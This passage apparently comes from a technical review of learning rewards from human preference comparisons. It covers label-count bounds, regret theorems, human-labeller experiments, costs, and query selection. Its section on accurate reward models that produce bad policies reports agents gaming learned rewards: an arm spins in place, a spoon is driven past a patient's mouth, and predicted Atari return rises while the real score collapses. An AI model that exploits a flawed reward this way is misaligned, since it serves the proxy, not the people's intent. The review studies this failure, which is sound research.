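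Finally, comparisons cannot determine the reward for anything that never happens in training. This makes no difference in a simulator where the button cannot jam, but it could matter on a real machine if the button jams.

### Counting bits

Since a two-way answer carries at most one bit, $N$ answers can come out in at most $2^N$ different ways, which allows an algorithm to distinguish at most $2^N$ candidate rewards. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the aim is to find every weight to within $\varepsilon$. Each weight then falls into one of $1/\varepsilon$ intervals, which makes $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ combinations. Setting $2^N$ at least equal to that number gives

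$$N \ge d\,\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

*Greedy sign-based box splitting* (Anikin, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form for finding the lowest point of a function when an algorithm can learn only which of two function values is larger.

With 10 weights and a precision of 0.05, each weight has 20 intervals, so there are $20^{10}$ combinations, or about 10 trillion. Identifying the right one takes at least $10\log_2 20\approx 43$ answers. For the eight weights in Lunar Lander, the minimum would be about 35, less than a quarter of the number Muslimani and colleagues used.

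These are minimums for locating the weights, and finding a good policy can take less information. For example, an agent that only has to know which of four actions is best needs two bits. In practice, training uses many more comparisons than this count suggests.

To reach the minimum number of comparisons, each question has to split the remaining candidates in half, as in a number-guessing game. This is possible with one weight but, according to *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), generally impossible with more. The paper studies how many comparisons it takes to rank $n$ objects by their features. Even with two features, some arrangements of the objects require at least $n-1$ comparisons in the worst case.

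The number of comparisons needed also depends on whether the algorithm can choose each question based on earlier answers. *As you like it* (2018) shows that a fixed list of comparisons that has to work for every possible target must grow roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore roughly doubles the list, whereas it would add only $d$ comparisons if the questions were ideal. People who label an offline collection in one go are working through a fixed list.

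If people give the wrong answer one time in ten, like Lee and colleagues' mistaken teacher, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum of 43 rises to about 81. If all the pairs are so close that people choose the better clip only 73% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.16 bits and the minimum is about 270. Easier pairs produce fewer mistakes but are often uninformative. When the algorithm can already predict an answer with 95% confidence, that answer provides at most 0.29 bits. The best questions are those a person can answer with confidence but the algorithm can't yet predict, and these can be hard to find.

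The count also assumes that somebody has supplied the features. A neural reward model has to learn them, and may have hundreds of thousands of weights. Multiplying that number by 4.32 would be meaningless, because many settings of the weights give the same predictions. There is no agreed number to use for $d$ instead. Such a network can represent far more reward functions than ten weights can, so the answers have more to rule out. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) reports that InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, used about 30,000 pieces of human feedback.

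### Guarantees for the trained agent

Most people who train an agent care more about its behaviour than about the weights in its reward. The theorems in this area therefore bound the *shortfall*, the amount by which the agent's expected return falls below the best possible. Below, $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall the designer is willing to accept.

Small shortfalls take many answers to detect. If the true returns of two runs differ by 0.05, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose the better run 51.2% of the time. It takes about 6,400 answers to the same question to put that preference two standard errors from 50%. For a shortfall of $\varepsilon$, the number of answers grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, much faster than the logarithm in the bit count. Zhu and colleagues prove that for some problems with $d$ features and $n$ labelled pairs, no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller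 than a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$.

Large gaps are a problem too. The difference between a gap of 5 and a gap of 6 is the difference between choosing the better run 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so it takes a great many answers to tell which it is. The theorems measure this difficulty with a number $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible gap $x$:

$$\kappa = 2+e^{x}+e^{-x}$$

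This is about 5 when the largest gap is 1, about 150 when it is 5, and about 22,000 when it is 10.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a method that does all its exploring before anyone labels anything:

1. The agent explores without a reward and learns how the environment responds to its actions.
2. The algorithm looks for pairs of policies whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs do not cover, and records a run from each policy.
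3. People label all the pairs.
4. The algorithm fits the reward to the labels and finds the best policy for it.

Their theorem assumes Bradley–Terry answers and a reward that is linear in $d$ known features. It guarantees, with high probability, a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ after a number of labels on the order of

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for the length of a run and the size of the features and weights. The number of states and actions does not appear. A larger environment takes more exploring, but it doesn't take more human answers unless the reward itself is more complicated. An earlier algorithm needed a label for every pair of runs, so its labelling costs also grew with the square of the number of states.

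The formula is useful for showing how the number of labels needed changes. Halving the acceptable shortfall quadruples it, and so does doubling the number of features. But the formula is useless for forecasting the number itself. With 10 features, returns between 0 and 1, and a shortfall of 0.05, it gives about a million labels. If returns can reach 5, it gives about 900 million.

Zhan and colleagues can slow the exponential growth of $\kappa$ by having people compare single actions, judging each by how well the run would go if the best policy took over afterwards. This helps because the gaps between actions are usually much smaller than the gaps between whole runs. But people would have to know how the best policy would continue, which is a lot to expect of someone watching a robot.

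The second step has a more practical problem, because it requires a search over pairs of policies that nobody knows how to do efficiently, even in small environments. Wu and Sun's algorithm avoids this search. In each round, it adds random noise to its estimates of the reward and of future returns, then follows the policy that looks best. The noise is larger where the data are less informative, which leads the agent to try things it knows little about. It then draws several plausible reward functions and asks a person to compare two runs only if these functions disagree enough about the pair.

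The two runs come from the current policy and the previous one. Christiano and colleagues compared clips from the same policy, and Wu and Sun point out that such clips become more alike as the policy converges.

Their guarantee concerns *regret*, the total shortfall over all $T$ rounds of training. It assumes that both the reward and the environment's responses are linear in known features. For any $\beta$ between 0 and ½ (unrelated to the rationality constant), the algorithm can keep regret to the order of $T^{1-\beta}$ while asking on the order of $T^{2\beta}$ questions. With 10,000 rounds, and ignoring all other factors, the trade-off looks like this:

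| β | Total regret | Average shortfall per round | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| ¼ | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| ½ | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in regret requires a hundred times as many questions. A matching lower bound from earlier work shows that no algorithm can improve on these exponents in the worst case. The table omits other factors, which can be large. One term in the regret bound contains $d^{8.5}$, which is about 300 million for 10 features, though Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on $d$ may be far from tight.

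Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the random exploration but no longer assume that the environment is linear. They assume instead that a reinforcement-learning algorithm can reliably find a nearly best policy for any reward. The reward must still be linear and the answers must still follow Bradley–Terry. Their method reaches a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, with one question per round. This bound has one less factor of $\kappa$ than Zhan and colleagues' bound and one more factor of $d$, so it is smaller whenever $\kappa$ is larger than $d$. With 10 features and returns up to 5, it is smaller by a factor of 15.

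Asking one question per round would still require a person to be available throughout training. A second version of the algorithm therefore collects pairs of runs until they would increase its information about the weights by a fixed proportion, and then sends out a batch of questions. The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid, and the algorithm fills the batch by *experimental design*, repeatedly picking the pair that would shrink the ellipsoid's volume most. The number of batches grows only with $d\log T$, and several people can label a batch at the same time.

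The regret guarantee is the same as before, up to a constant. The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer questions overall, because in the worst case any method with regret on the order of $\sqrt T$ needs about $T$ questions. But the batch version used far fewer in a pole-balancing simulation with scripted labels, which suggests that the worst case is not typical.

The most general of these results comes from *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026), which replaces the weighted sum of features with a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two situations are. The reward can then be almost any smooth function, and what the algorithm learns about one situation carries over to similar ones. The environment's responses must be smooth in the same sense. With one Bradley–Terry answer per round, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so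 the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

It may go there extremely slowly. Their bound on the average shortfall shrinks as the number of rounds $K$ raised to the power

$$-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}, \qquad b = 1+\frac{2\nu}{m}$$

where $\nu$ measures smoothness and $m$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and an action. Take $\nu=2.5$, a common choice. With two dimensions, halving the bound takes about 33 times as many rounds. With ten dimensions, the power is −1/30, and halving the bound takes about a billion times as many. Under the linear theorems, it takes four times as many. Whether a better algorithm could do much better is an open question.

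### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring how well it predicts labels kept out of its training. High accuracy on this test does not mean that an agent trained on the reward will behave well.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give the example of a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In a simplified version, the true reward at each step is minus the distance between spoon and mouth. In every recorded run the spoon stays in front of the face, at distances such as 30, 20, 10 and 0 centimetres. The reward model instead learns minus the spoon's *position*, where position is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Position and distance are equal in all the recordings, so the model predicts every label correctly, including labels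 it was not trained on. But an agent that maximises the learned reward will move the spoon past the mouth, because 20 centimetres behind it the learned reward is +20, while the true reward is −20.

Something very similar happened in their experiments. They fitted reward models for three simulated tasks to about 52,000 scripted labels each, and trained agents on the results:

| Task | Accuracy on unseen labels | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
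|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward favoured this behaviour, giving the spinning agent a return of 45 and an agent that usually reached the target a return of 3, so poor training was not the cause. Testing on unseen labels had not revealed the problem because those labels came from the same kinds of runs as the training labels, and none of those runs looked like the spinning. Across the experiments, higher test accuracy sometimes went with worse behaviour.

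*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this mismatch the reward-model generalization gap. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an earlier example, in which an agent learned an Atari game from scratch using a finished reward model, with no further labels. The model's predicted return kept rising while the actual score collapsed.

More labels of the same kind don't necessarily help. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four actions in which the usual method, fitting the reward and then taking the action with the highest estimate, has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for any number of labels above one. The estimated reward still converges to the true one if errors are weighted by how often the actions appear in the labelled pairs, but this weighting almost ignores errors on rare actions. If a rare action wins its only comparison by luck, its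 estimate can be far too high, and the agent will choose it every time.

Their remedy is *pessimism*. The algorithm works out a range of plausible rewards and judges each policy by its lowest return under any of them, so actions that were rarely tested look bad until there is evidence for them. In the four-action problem, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. With neural networks, the range is hard to compute, so a common substitute is to penalise the agent for straying too far from the behaviour that people labelled. The penalty also prevents the agent from finding good behaviour unlike anything in the recordings.

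The other remedy is to keep correcting the reward model as the agent changes, as online labelling does. Tien and colleagues used a fixed set of labels, so their results provide little evidence about online methods. The reward model can be partly corrected even without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically refits it, giving more weight to the old examples that the current policy would probably produce. This made language models better at summarising and chatting. This method could not have helped with the spoon, because no recorded run had gone behind the patient's head.

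### What the theorems leave out

All of the guarantees assume that the probability of choosing a clip depends only on the difference in summed reward between the two clips. Wu and Sun allow this probability to follow curves other than the logistic one, but the algorithm has to be given the curve in advance. The assumption fits random slips of the finger reasonably well, but it doesn't fit consistent errors. If people always overlook how hard the care robot is pressing, extra answers only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong reward.

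Whether comparisons are better than ratings in theory depends on the assumptions about human error. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, find that comparisons do better when ratings are heavily biased and comparisons follow the standard model. When they assume equally strong bias and uncertainty in both, comparisons have no provable advantage. The case for comparisons therefore depends on evidence from psychology experiments that people make comparisons more reliably than they give ratings.

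The other gap is deep networks. The linear theorems assume the features are known, while the networks in most experiments learn their own. Pavlovic and colleagues' work on kernels comes closer, because a particular kernel describes how certain very wide networks learn, but they prove nothing about the reward models people train in practice. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume an algorithm that reliably finds a nearly best policy for any reward, which the standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms are not guaranteed to do.

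## Experiments with human labellers

A scripted teacher is programmed to choose between clips the way the theorems assume, so only experiments with people can show how far that assumption holds. These experiments are much rarer than those with scripted labels, and many use a single labeller per task, often one of the researchers.

### Fifteen benchmark tasks and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with human labellers in 2017. They hid the reward from the agent in eight standard simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors unfamiliar with the tasks and the algorithm compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. The researchers asked for 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time per task. One of the researchers did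 the labelling for two of the robot tasks because time was short.

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the hand-written reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 labels, all from a scripted teacher, they did slightly better than agents trained on the hand-written reward. Christiano and colleagues think this is because a learned reward also rewards behaviour that usually comes before success, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier.

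The games were harder. Agents trained on scripted labels improved a great deal on Space Invaders and Breakout but never caught up with ordinary reinforcement learning. On Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, scripted labels eventually brought the agent close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent trained on human labels never got past the first stage. Christiano and colleagues suspect that very short clips of this game are confusing to watch.

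Enduro went the other way. It is a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars, and an untrained agent almost never manages that by accident. An agent that learns from the game's own score therefore has little to go on, and neither does one that learns from scripted labels. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers beat the one trained on the score. (A different standard algorithm does about as well as their agent from the score alone.)

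Each of these human results comes from a single run, while the scripted results are averages of five runs for each robot task and three for each game. Learning curves vary a lot between runs, so the result on any one task could be luck, but the pattern across all fifteen tasks is more trustworthy.

The researchers also taught three behaviours for which no reward existed, answering the questions themselves. After 900 answers, given in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot called Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars, although changes in the background disrupted this. Teaching such behaviours is the purpose of the method, but these results are also the hardest to assess, because the only evidence of success is that the videos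 look right. In a later demonstration, *Preference Transformer* used 300 human answers to teach Hopper a double backflip. A standard reward model failed at this because a single state doesn't show how many turns the robot has completed.

Labelling also had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels for Pong at the start, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and the rallies went on forever. A scripted teacher gave the labels in this test, so human error can't have been the cause. The early clips did not contain the play that would have exposed the gap in the reward model.

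### The design work that remained

Nobody wrote a reward for the agents in these experiments, but people still made many choices about the setup, some of which made the test stricter. In the usual versions of the robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over, which reveals something about the goal even if the agent never sees a reward. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games, and the speedometer in Enduro, so that the reward model could not read them off the screen.

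The researchers also made the test easier by dropping the penalty for large motor forces from the standard robot rewards, because a person watching a clip can't see forces. That is reasonable for comparing people with a formula on equal terms, but it means the agents "nearly matched" a reward that included only what people could see. Anyone who wants a robot that saves energy or reduces wear on its joints would still have to write that part of the reward by hand or find a way to show it on screen.

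Showing people single frames instead of clips would have required far more comparisons. People took a while to work out what was happening in very short clips, but beyond a certain length, their answering time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which this was true. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent. The rate of questions then fell gradually, and had halved by two million steps of training.

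The contractors' instructions contained most of the knowledge about the tasks. For Hopper, contractors were to prioritise movement of the robot's centre to the right and break ties by the centre's height. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright came first and speed second. Before labelling a game, contractors had to play it for five minutes.

Some of these rules are almost formulas. In the Reacher task, an arm has to keep its tip near a red dot, and the instructions ranked a clip in which the tip is near for a while and far for a while below one in which it stays at an intermediate distance. Suppose the tip spends half of one clip on the dot and half 20 centimetres away, and all of another clip 10 centimetres away. The average distance is the same in both, so a labeller who follows the rule is teaching a penalty that grows faster than distance, such as its square, which averages 200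 in the first clip and 100 in the second.

For the benchmark tasks, then, much of the heuristic knowledge was now in the labellers' instructions instead of the reward formula. It probably does less harm there. An instruction like "upright first, then speed" doesn't require anyone to choose weights, which Booth's participants did badly, and a sentence of English is easier to check than a row of coefficients. The instructions still affected the results, though. On Ant, the agent trained on human labels did much better than the one trained on scripted labels, apparently because labellers were told to prefer upright robots. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it worked less well.

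The contractors also had instructions to judge only what happened in the clip. This suits the Bradley–Terry model because the learning algorithm accounts for what comes later. The Enduro labellers seem to have ignored this rule when they rewarded cars for getting close to overtaking, and their agent performed better as a result.

The backflip had no reward formula to paraphrase, and the researchers already knew what they wanted to see. In this case the heuristics largely disappeared, or at least the labeller didn't have to write them down.

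### Thirty-six dollars

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours, which costs $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari agent costs about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further already had diminishing returns. On their figures, halving the number of labels would save $18 per agent, and even free labels would cut the total from $61 to $25. The 700 labels for a robot task would cost about $6.

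Most later papers express more concern about the cost of labelling. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the burden of labelling unsustainable and say its cost holds the method back. The two papers are counting different things, and wages have not risen enough to explain the difference.

The $36 pays for one agent that plays one game, and the answers about Pong are useless for Breakout. A household robot with 200 skills, at five hours each, would need 1,000 hours of answers. These would cost only $7,250 at the same wage, but in a private home the owner would presumably have to spend those hours answering.

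The estimate also assumes that anyone can judge the clips, which is true of Pong. But *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that many offline studies use the same human labels, which come from domain experts working to specific criteria. If an expert costs $100 an hour, the five hours cost $500, or twenty times the cost of the computing.

The estimate covers only the time spent answering, not the time spent waiting, and online labelling needs somebody to be available whenever the agent has new clips. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone on one person's answers. The whole process took 4 hours and 43 minutes for 1,064 pairs of clips, an average of 16 seconds per pair, although each clip lasted only 1.25 seconds.

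The waiting would be much longer with physical robots. The Atari agents practised for 50 million steps, or about 39 days of play at normal speed, which a computer simulated in roughly a day. A real arm can't run faster than real time. Training would keep the arm busy for weeks, so the labels would be a small part of the total cost, but a labeller would have to be on call the whole time.

Researchers also have to collect answers repeatedly. Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms on four tasks with ten runs each. Doing this with people, at 1,000 answers per run and 4 seconds per answer, would take 80,000 answers and 89 hours. The wages would be affordable, at about $640. But every change to an algorithm produces new behaviour and therefore new clips, so researchers can't reuse the old answers and would have to repeat the 89 hours of labelling. Lee and colleagues call human input prohibitive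 because it makes quick evaluation hard, and the delay does seem a better reason than the money.

Offline studies avoid this, because the recordings stay the same and many papers can use one set of answers. A common choice is the set collected for *Preference Transformer*, in which the researchers themselves compared 500 pairs for each of two walking datasets and 100 for most of the others. They report that most datasets, including some with 500 pairs, took at most ten minutes. For 500 pairs, that would be at most 1.2 seconds per answer, so the true time was probably longer. Much of the evidence described as human in offline work comes from a few hundred choices by a handful of specialists.

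Anyone who wants to train a single simulated agent and can judge its behaviour at a glance should probably just answer the questions. Methods that reduce the number of labels needed are more useful when there are many tasks, when only experts can judge the behaviour, or when the labeller has to wait for a machine.

### People compared with scripted teachers

Scripted labels are a convenient substitute for human answers, but the 2017 experiments suggest that human answers are moderately worse. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones, except on Ant, where they did better. On most of the games, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse. They often did about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels, meaning that 5,500 human answers were worth about 3,300 scripted ones.

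Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors answered some questions wrongly and that those who worked on the same run applied different standards. Working hours may also have mattered, because when labels arrive in bursts, too many of them describe the same stage of training. One contractor who strayed from the schedule made Hopper's progress irregular.

Lee and colleagues tried to program such errors into their flawed teachers. Training the reward model on softened labels instead of all-or-nothing ones, a standard remedy for wrong answers, did not help.

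How random the "stochastic" teacher is depends on the scale of the benchmark's rewards. With the rationality constant at 1, the teacher picks the better of two clips 62% of the time if their rewards differ by 0.5. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises this to 99.3%, even though the task and what the teacher can see are unchanged. The mistaken teacher's 10% error rate is also an assumption, and Lee and colleagues accept that none of their teachers may match real behaviour exactly. Apart from the short-sighted one, the flawed teachers also don't consistently misjudge any particular kind of behaviour.

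Luu and colleagues made a more recent comparison with people. Their method starts from only ten labelled pairs per dataset and infers the rest by comparing videos. They ran it once with ten scripted answers and once with ten human ones:

| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, recordings of practice | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, half expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 |
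| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The text refers to six datasets, but the table has seven, and the averages are correct for seven. The first three rows are scores on the benchmark's reward, scaled so that an expert gets about 100. The other four are success rates in per cent, so each average combines scaled scores with percentages.

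Most of the gap comes from one row, the expert Walker recordings, where human labels lowered the score by 17 points, well beyond the variation between runs. Without the two Walker rows, human labels do very slightly better. The people who labelled the four arm tasks had no background in robotics, and this seems to have done no harm. Still, each comparison replaces only ten answers, so it is weak evidence of how people and programs would compare over thousands.

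The table also leaves out recordings of Hopper's practice, the one dataset on which scripted labels failed. Even large numbers of scripted labels were ineffective there with every baseline, so Luu and colleagues used human labels throughout for that dataset. Including it would presumably have made human labels look better in the comparison.

Other studies suggest that the gap depends on the algorithm. In *Preference Transformer*, the standard reward model and an alternative with memory both did worse with human labels than with scripted ones on some of the easier tasks, while the paper's new model did well with either. With human labels on four maze datasets, the standard model averaged 20 points, against 49 for the new model and 59 for the benchmark's own reward. The new model can take account of what happened earlier in a clip and give some moments more weight, as a person might. *Direct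 Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one combination of reward model and learning algorithm did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones.

If some algorithms' performance drops more than others' when people replace the scripted teacher, a ranking based on scripted labels may not hold for human labels. A known drop of, say, 40% across all algorithms would be less of a problem, because researchers could allow for it.

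The little evidence from ordinary users is encouraging. Shin and colleagues recruited six people and asked each for 100 answers about a robot in a maze. All six taught it to circle anticlockwise. On a second task, reaching a goal, the best version of the method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Combining everyone's answers gave a better result than most individuals' answers did alone. Shin and colleagues attributed this to the larger number of answers.

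### Testing a method against the formula it replaces

Learning from preferences is meant for tasks where nobody can write a good reward function. But researchers usually test it on tasks that already have one, and they use that function both to answer the preference questions and to score the agent.

Having a program answer in place of people also makes the problem easier, even when noise is added to the answers. A reward that explains the answers is certain to exist, and it adds up over the steps of a clip, as the reward model assumes. The program can also distinguish clips that would look identical to a person, because it has access to motor forces, and its answers never reflect a mistake about what the robot is doing.

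Using human labels removes only half of the circularity if the score still comes from the benchmark's reward formula. A labeller who prefers a more graceful walk will then appear to have given worse answers. *Preference Transformer* justifies this scoring on the grounds that its labellers were experts in the field, which presumably means that they knew what the benchmark rewarded. Christiano's contractors had instructions that paraphrased the benchmark's goals. To a large extent, then, the people in these experiments were also giving the answers the formula would have given.

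In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) worry that thousands of comparisons will tire people out. They propose letting people say how strongly they prefer a clip, and report cutting human input by up to 30%. But they calculate the "human" preferences from the task's reward with a program, which doesn't get tired, so the experiment can't test whether the method makes labelling less tiring. The program scales the rewards from 0 to 1 and sets the strength of a preference by the winning clip alone, where 1 means an absolute preference and 0.5 means none. If two clips score 0.95 and 0.94, the result is 0.975. If they score 0.30 and 0.05, it is 0.65, though a person would surely feel more strongly about this second pair.

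Learned rewards are hard to evaluate when the true reward is unknown. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews how researchers in human–robot interaction evaluate them. Most either compare the learned weights with the true ones or calculate how much true reward the resulting behaviour earns. Both methods need a simulated user whose reward the researchers know.

Measures of how well an estimate matches a person's preferences can still mislead. In one example, a user cares equally about a short path and a smooth ride, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Two estimates of these weights, 0.4 and 0.6 and then 0.6 and 0.4, are equally close to the truth, but which one does better depends on the route. On one route, the first estimate earns −5.92 and the second −6.36, where the best possible is −5.84. With a different destination, the first earns −3.56 and the second earns −3.39,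 the best possible. Across many random versions of two driving problems, the correlation between an estimate's performance in one setting and its performance in another averaged below 0.5.

A third measure is how well the learned reward predicts a person's answers to new questions. It works with real users because it does not require a known reward. However, it is indirect, and the result depends on which questions are in the test. The reward model for Tien's spinning robot arm passed such a test easily.

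Scripted experiments are still the only practical way to repeat a comparison often enough to trust it. People can complement them by judging the final behaviour without knowing which method produced it. For *Preference Transformer*, the researchers judged agents in the mazes this way and preferred those trained with the new reward model. This is a useful check, even though they were judging their own work.

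### Loops with a drone

The drone experiment by Merk and colleagues comes closer to the method's purpose, because it is hard to write a formula for how a stunt should look. The main task was the powerloop, a vertical circle flown repeatedly. The hand-written reward had one term for speed along the circle, one for staying in its plane, and one penalising jerky commands. One person, who had also written this reward, then compared 1,064 pairs of simulated flights and discarded 64 as impossible to judge.

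The designer's choices agreed with the designer's own formula in 561 of 924 cases (60.7%), not counting ties. Guessing would have given about 50%. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses what an observer values, such as smoothness and timing.

That may be right, but the number alone isn't enough to show it. The algorithm deliberately chose some of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, and such pairs may well be harder to judge than average. Nobody reports showing the designer the same pair twice, so we don't know how consistent the designer's choices were. The formula also penalises jerky commands, which may hardly show in a clip of just over a second. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that viewers can't see quantities like energy use and that their judgement depends on the camera angle, so some of the disagreement could come from the viewer's limitations.

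The flights are better evidence. The agent trained on human labels flew continuous powerloops on a real 220-gram drone, with no further training outside the simulator. The agents trained on scripted labels and on the hand-written reward did too, so the experiment doesn't show that training on human labels made the agent fly better. But the team then used human preferences alone, with the same settings, to teach a vertical eight, a new figure for which nobody had written a reward. The real drone flew that figure too.

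Merk and colleagues also report that their version of the method reached 88% of the performance of the hand-written reward, compared with 55% for an earlier version. Each figure comes from three runs with scripted labels, and results varied widely between runs. They suggest that non-experts could teach new skills this way, which is plausible, but their only labeller was an expert.

### What labellers believe about the world

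A person who judges behaviour also needs some idea of what it will lead to. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether changing people's expectations changes their judgements. The 211 participants, mostly students, helped an elf plan a route across a grid with holes. The goal was always to reach a cookie without falling in.

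Participants read one of two notes, chosen at random. One described the ground as stable and the edges of the holes as safe, while the other described the tiles as slippery and sloping towards the holes. Participants then rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. After that, they chose between pairs of routes, corrected routes by dragging them, and placed obstacles to interrupt routes they disliked. They never saw the elf walk, so they could not check what they had read.

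The note shifted the labellers' answers by about one standard deviation towards or away from the cautious routes. Roughly half of this shift was explained by changes in how they rated the risk of slipping. The rest may reflect a belief which a single five-point question doesn't measure well, or a wish to give the answers the note seemed to favour. The shift was similar for all three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would not have avoided it.

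A reward model trained on these answers would not have the note as an input. If the ground is stable but people choose the long way round because they think it is slippery, the model will represent their choices as a preference for keeping away from edges. This error is consistent, unlike a teacher's random mistakes, so more labels would not correct it.

Shaheen and colleagues did not train an agent on the answers, so it is unknown how much damage the shift would do. Their notes also created a starker contrast than most real misunderstandings would. In the usual experiments, people watch the agent move, and someone who sees the elf walk safely along an edge might change their mind. But if the first few answers teach the agent to avoid edges, people may never see that the edges were safe.

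## Benchmark experiments on choosing which questions to ask

How much an agent learns from a given number of answers depends on which clips people see. The simplest method picks pairs at random from the agent's recorded behaviour, but early in training this wastes most of the answers. Suppose the arm in the button task touches the button in one clip out of 20. Then neither clip shows contact in 90% of random pairs, and people spend nearly all their time comparing clips of the arm twitching.

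Researchers have tried to learn more from each question by choosing the pairs of clips more carefully and by asking people for more than a choice between the two.

### Asking where reward models disagree

Optimal experimental design, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use to fill a batch of questions, needs known features, so with neural reward models researchers usually pick pairs by disagreement instead. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure in later systems such as PEBBLE:

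1. Train three reward models on the same answers, each from different random starting weights.
2. Draw a large batch of pairs at random.
3. For each pair, compute each model's predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip.
4. Show people the pairs for which the three predictions vary most.

Here are three pairs from the button task, with invented numbers. The gap is the first clip's predicted reward minus the second's.

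| Pair | Gap according to each model | Predicted chance that the first clip wins | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching against twitching | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 52%, 48%, 50% | 2 points |
| Grazing the button against hovering | 2, −1, 0.5 | 88%, 27%, 62% | 25 points |
| Full press against twitching | 3, 4, 5 | 95%, 98%, 99% | 2 points |

The algorithm would ask about the second pair. All three models give predictions near 50% for the first pair and confidently predict the same answer for the third, so asking about either would reveal little about which model is right. If each model is equally likely to be right, an answer about the second pair provides about 0.2 bits of information on average, compared with 0.01 bits or less for the others. A rule that picks the pair with the average prediction closest to 50% would choose the first pair, the twitching, and gain almost no information.

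Choosing questions by how much reward models disagree is a sensible idea, but it has a poor record. Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, and found that selecting by disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing at random. A script supplied the labels, so the result can't be due to difficult questions confusing human labellers. Christiano and colleagues wanted to estimate how much each answer would help, and they called disagreement a crude approximation of that. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which elaborate selection methods barely beat random pairs.

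### Questions about behaviour the agent has given up

Hu and colleagues attribute this to what they call *query-policy misalignment*. Systems like PEBBLE draw clips from a large store of past behaviour. An answer about how the arm twitched an hour ago may make the reward model more accurate overall, but it does little to help an arm that now hovers over the button learn what to do next.

One experiment demonstrated the problem with an agent that had to learn to cross a square to reach a goal from only eight questions, each comparing two five-step clips. Whether PEBBLE chose the pairs at random or by disagreement, they often came from parts of the square the agent no longer visited. The agent learned faster when the clips came from its latest runs.

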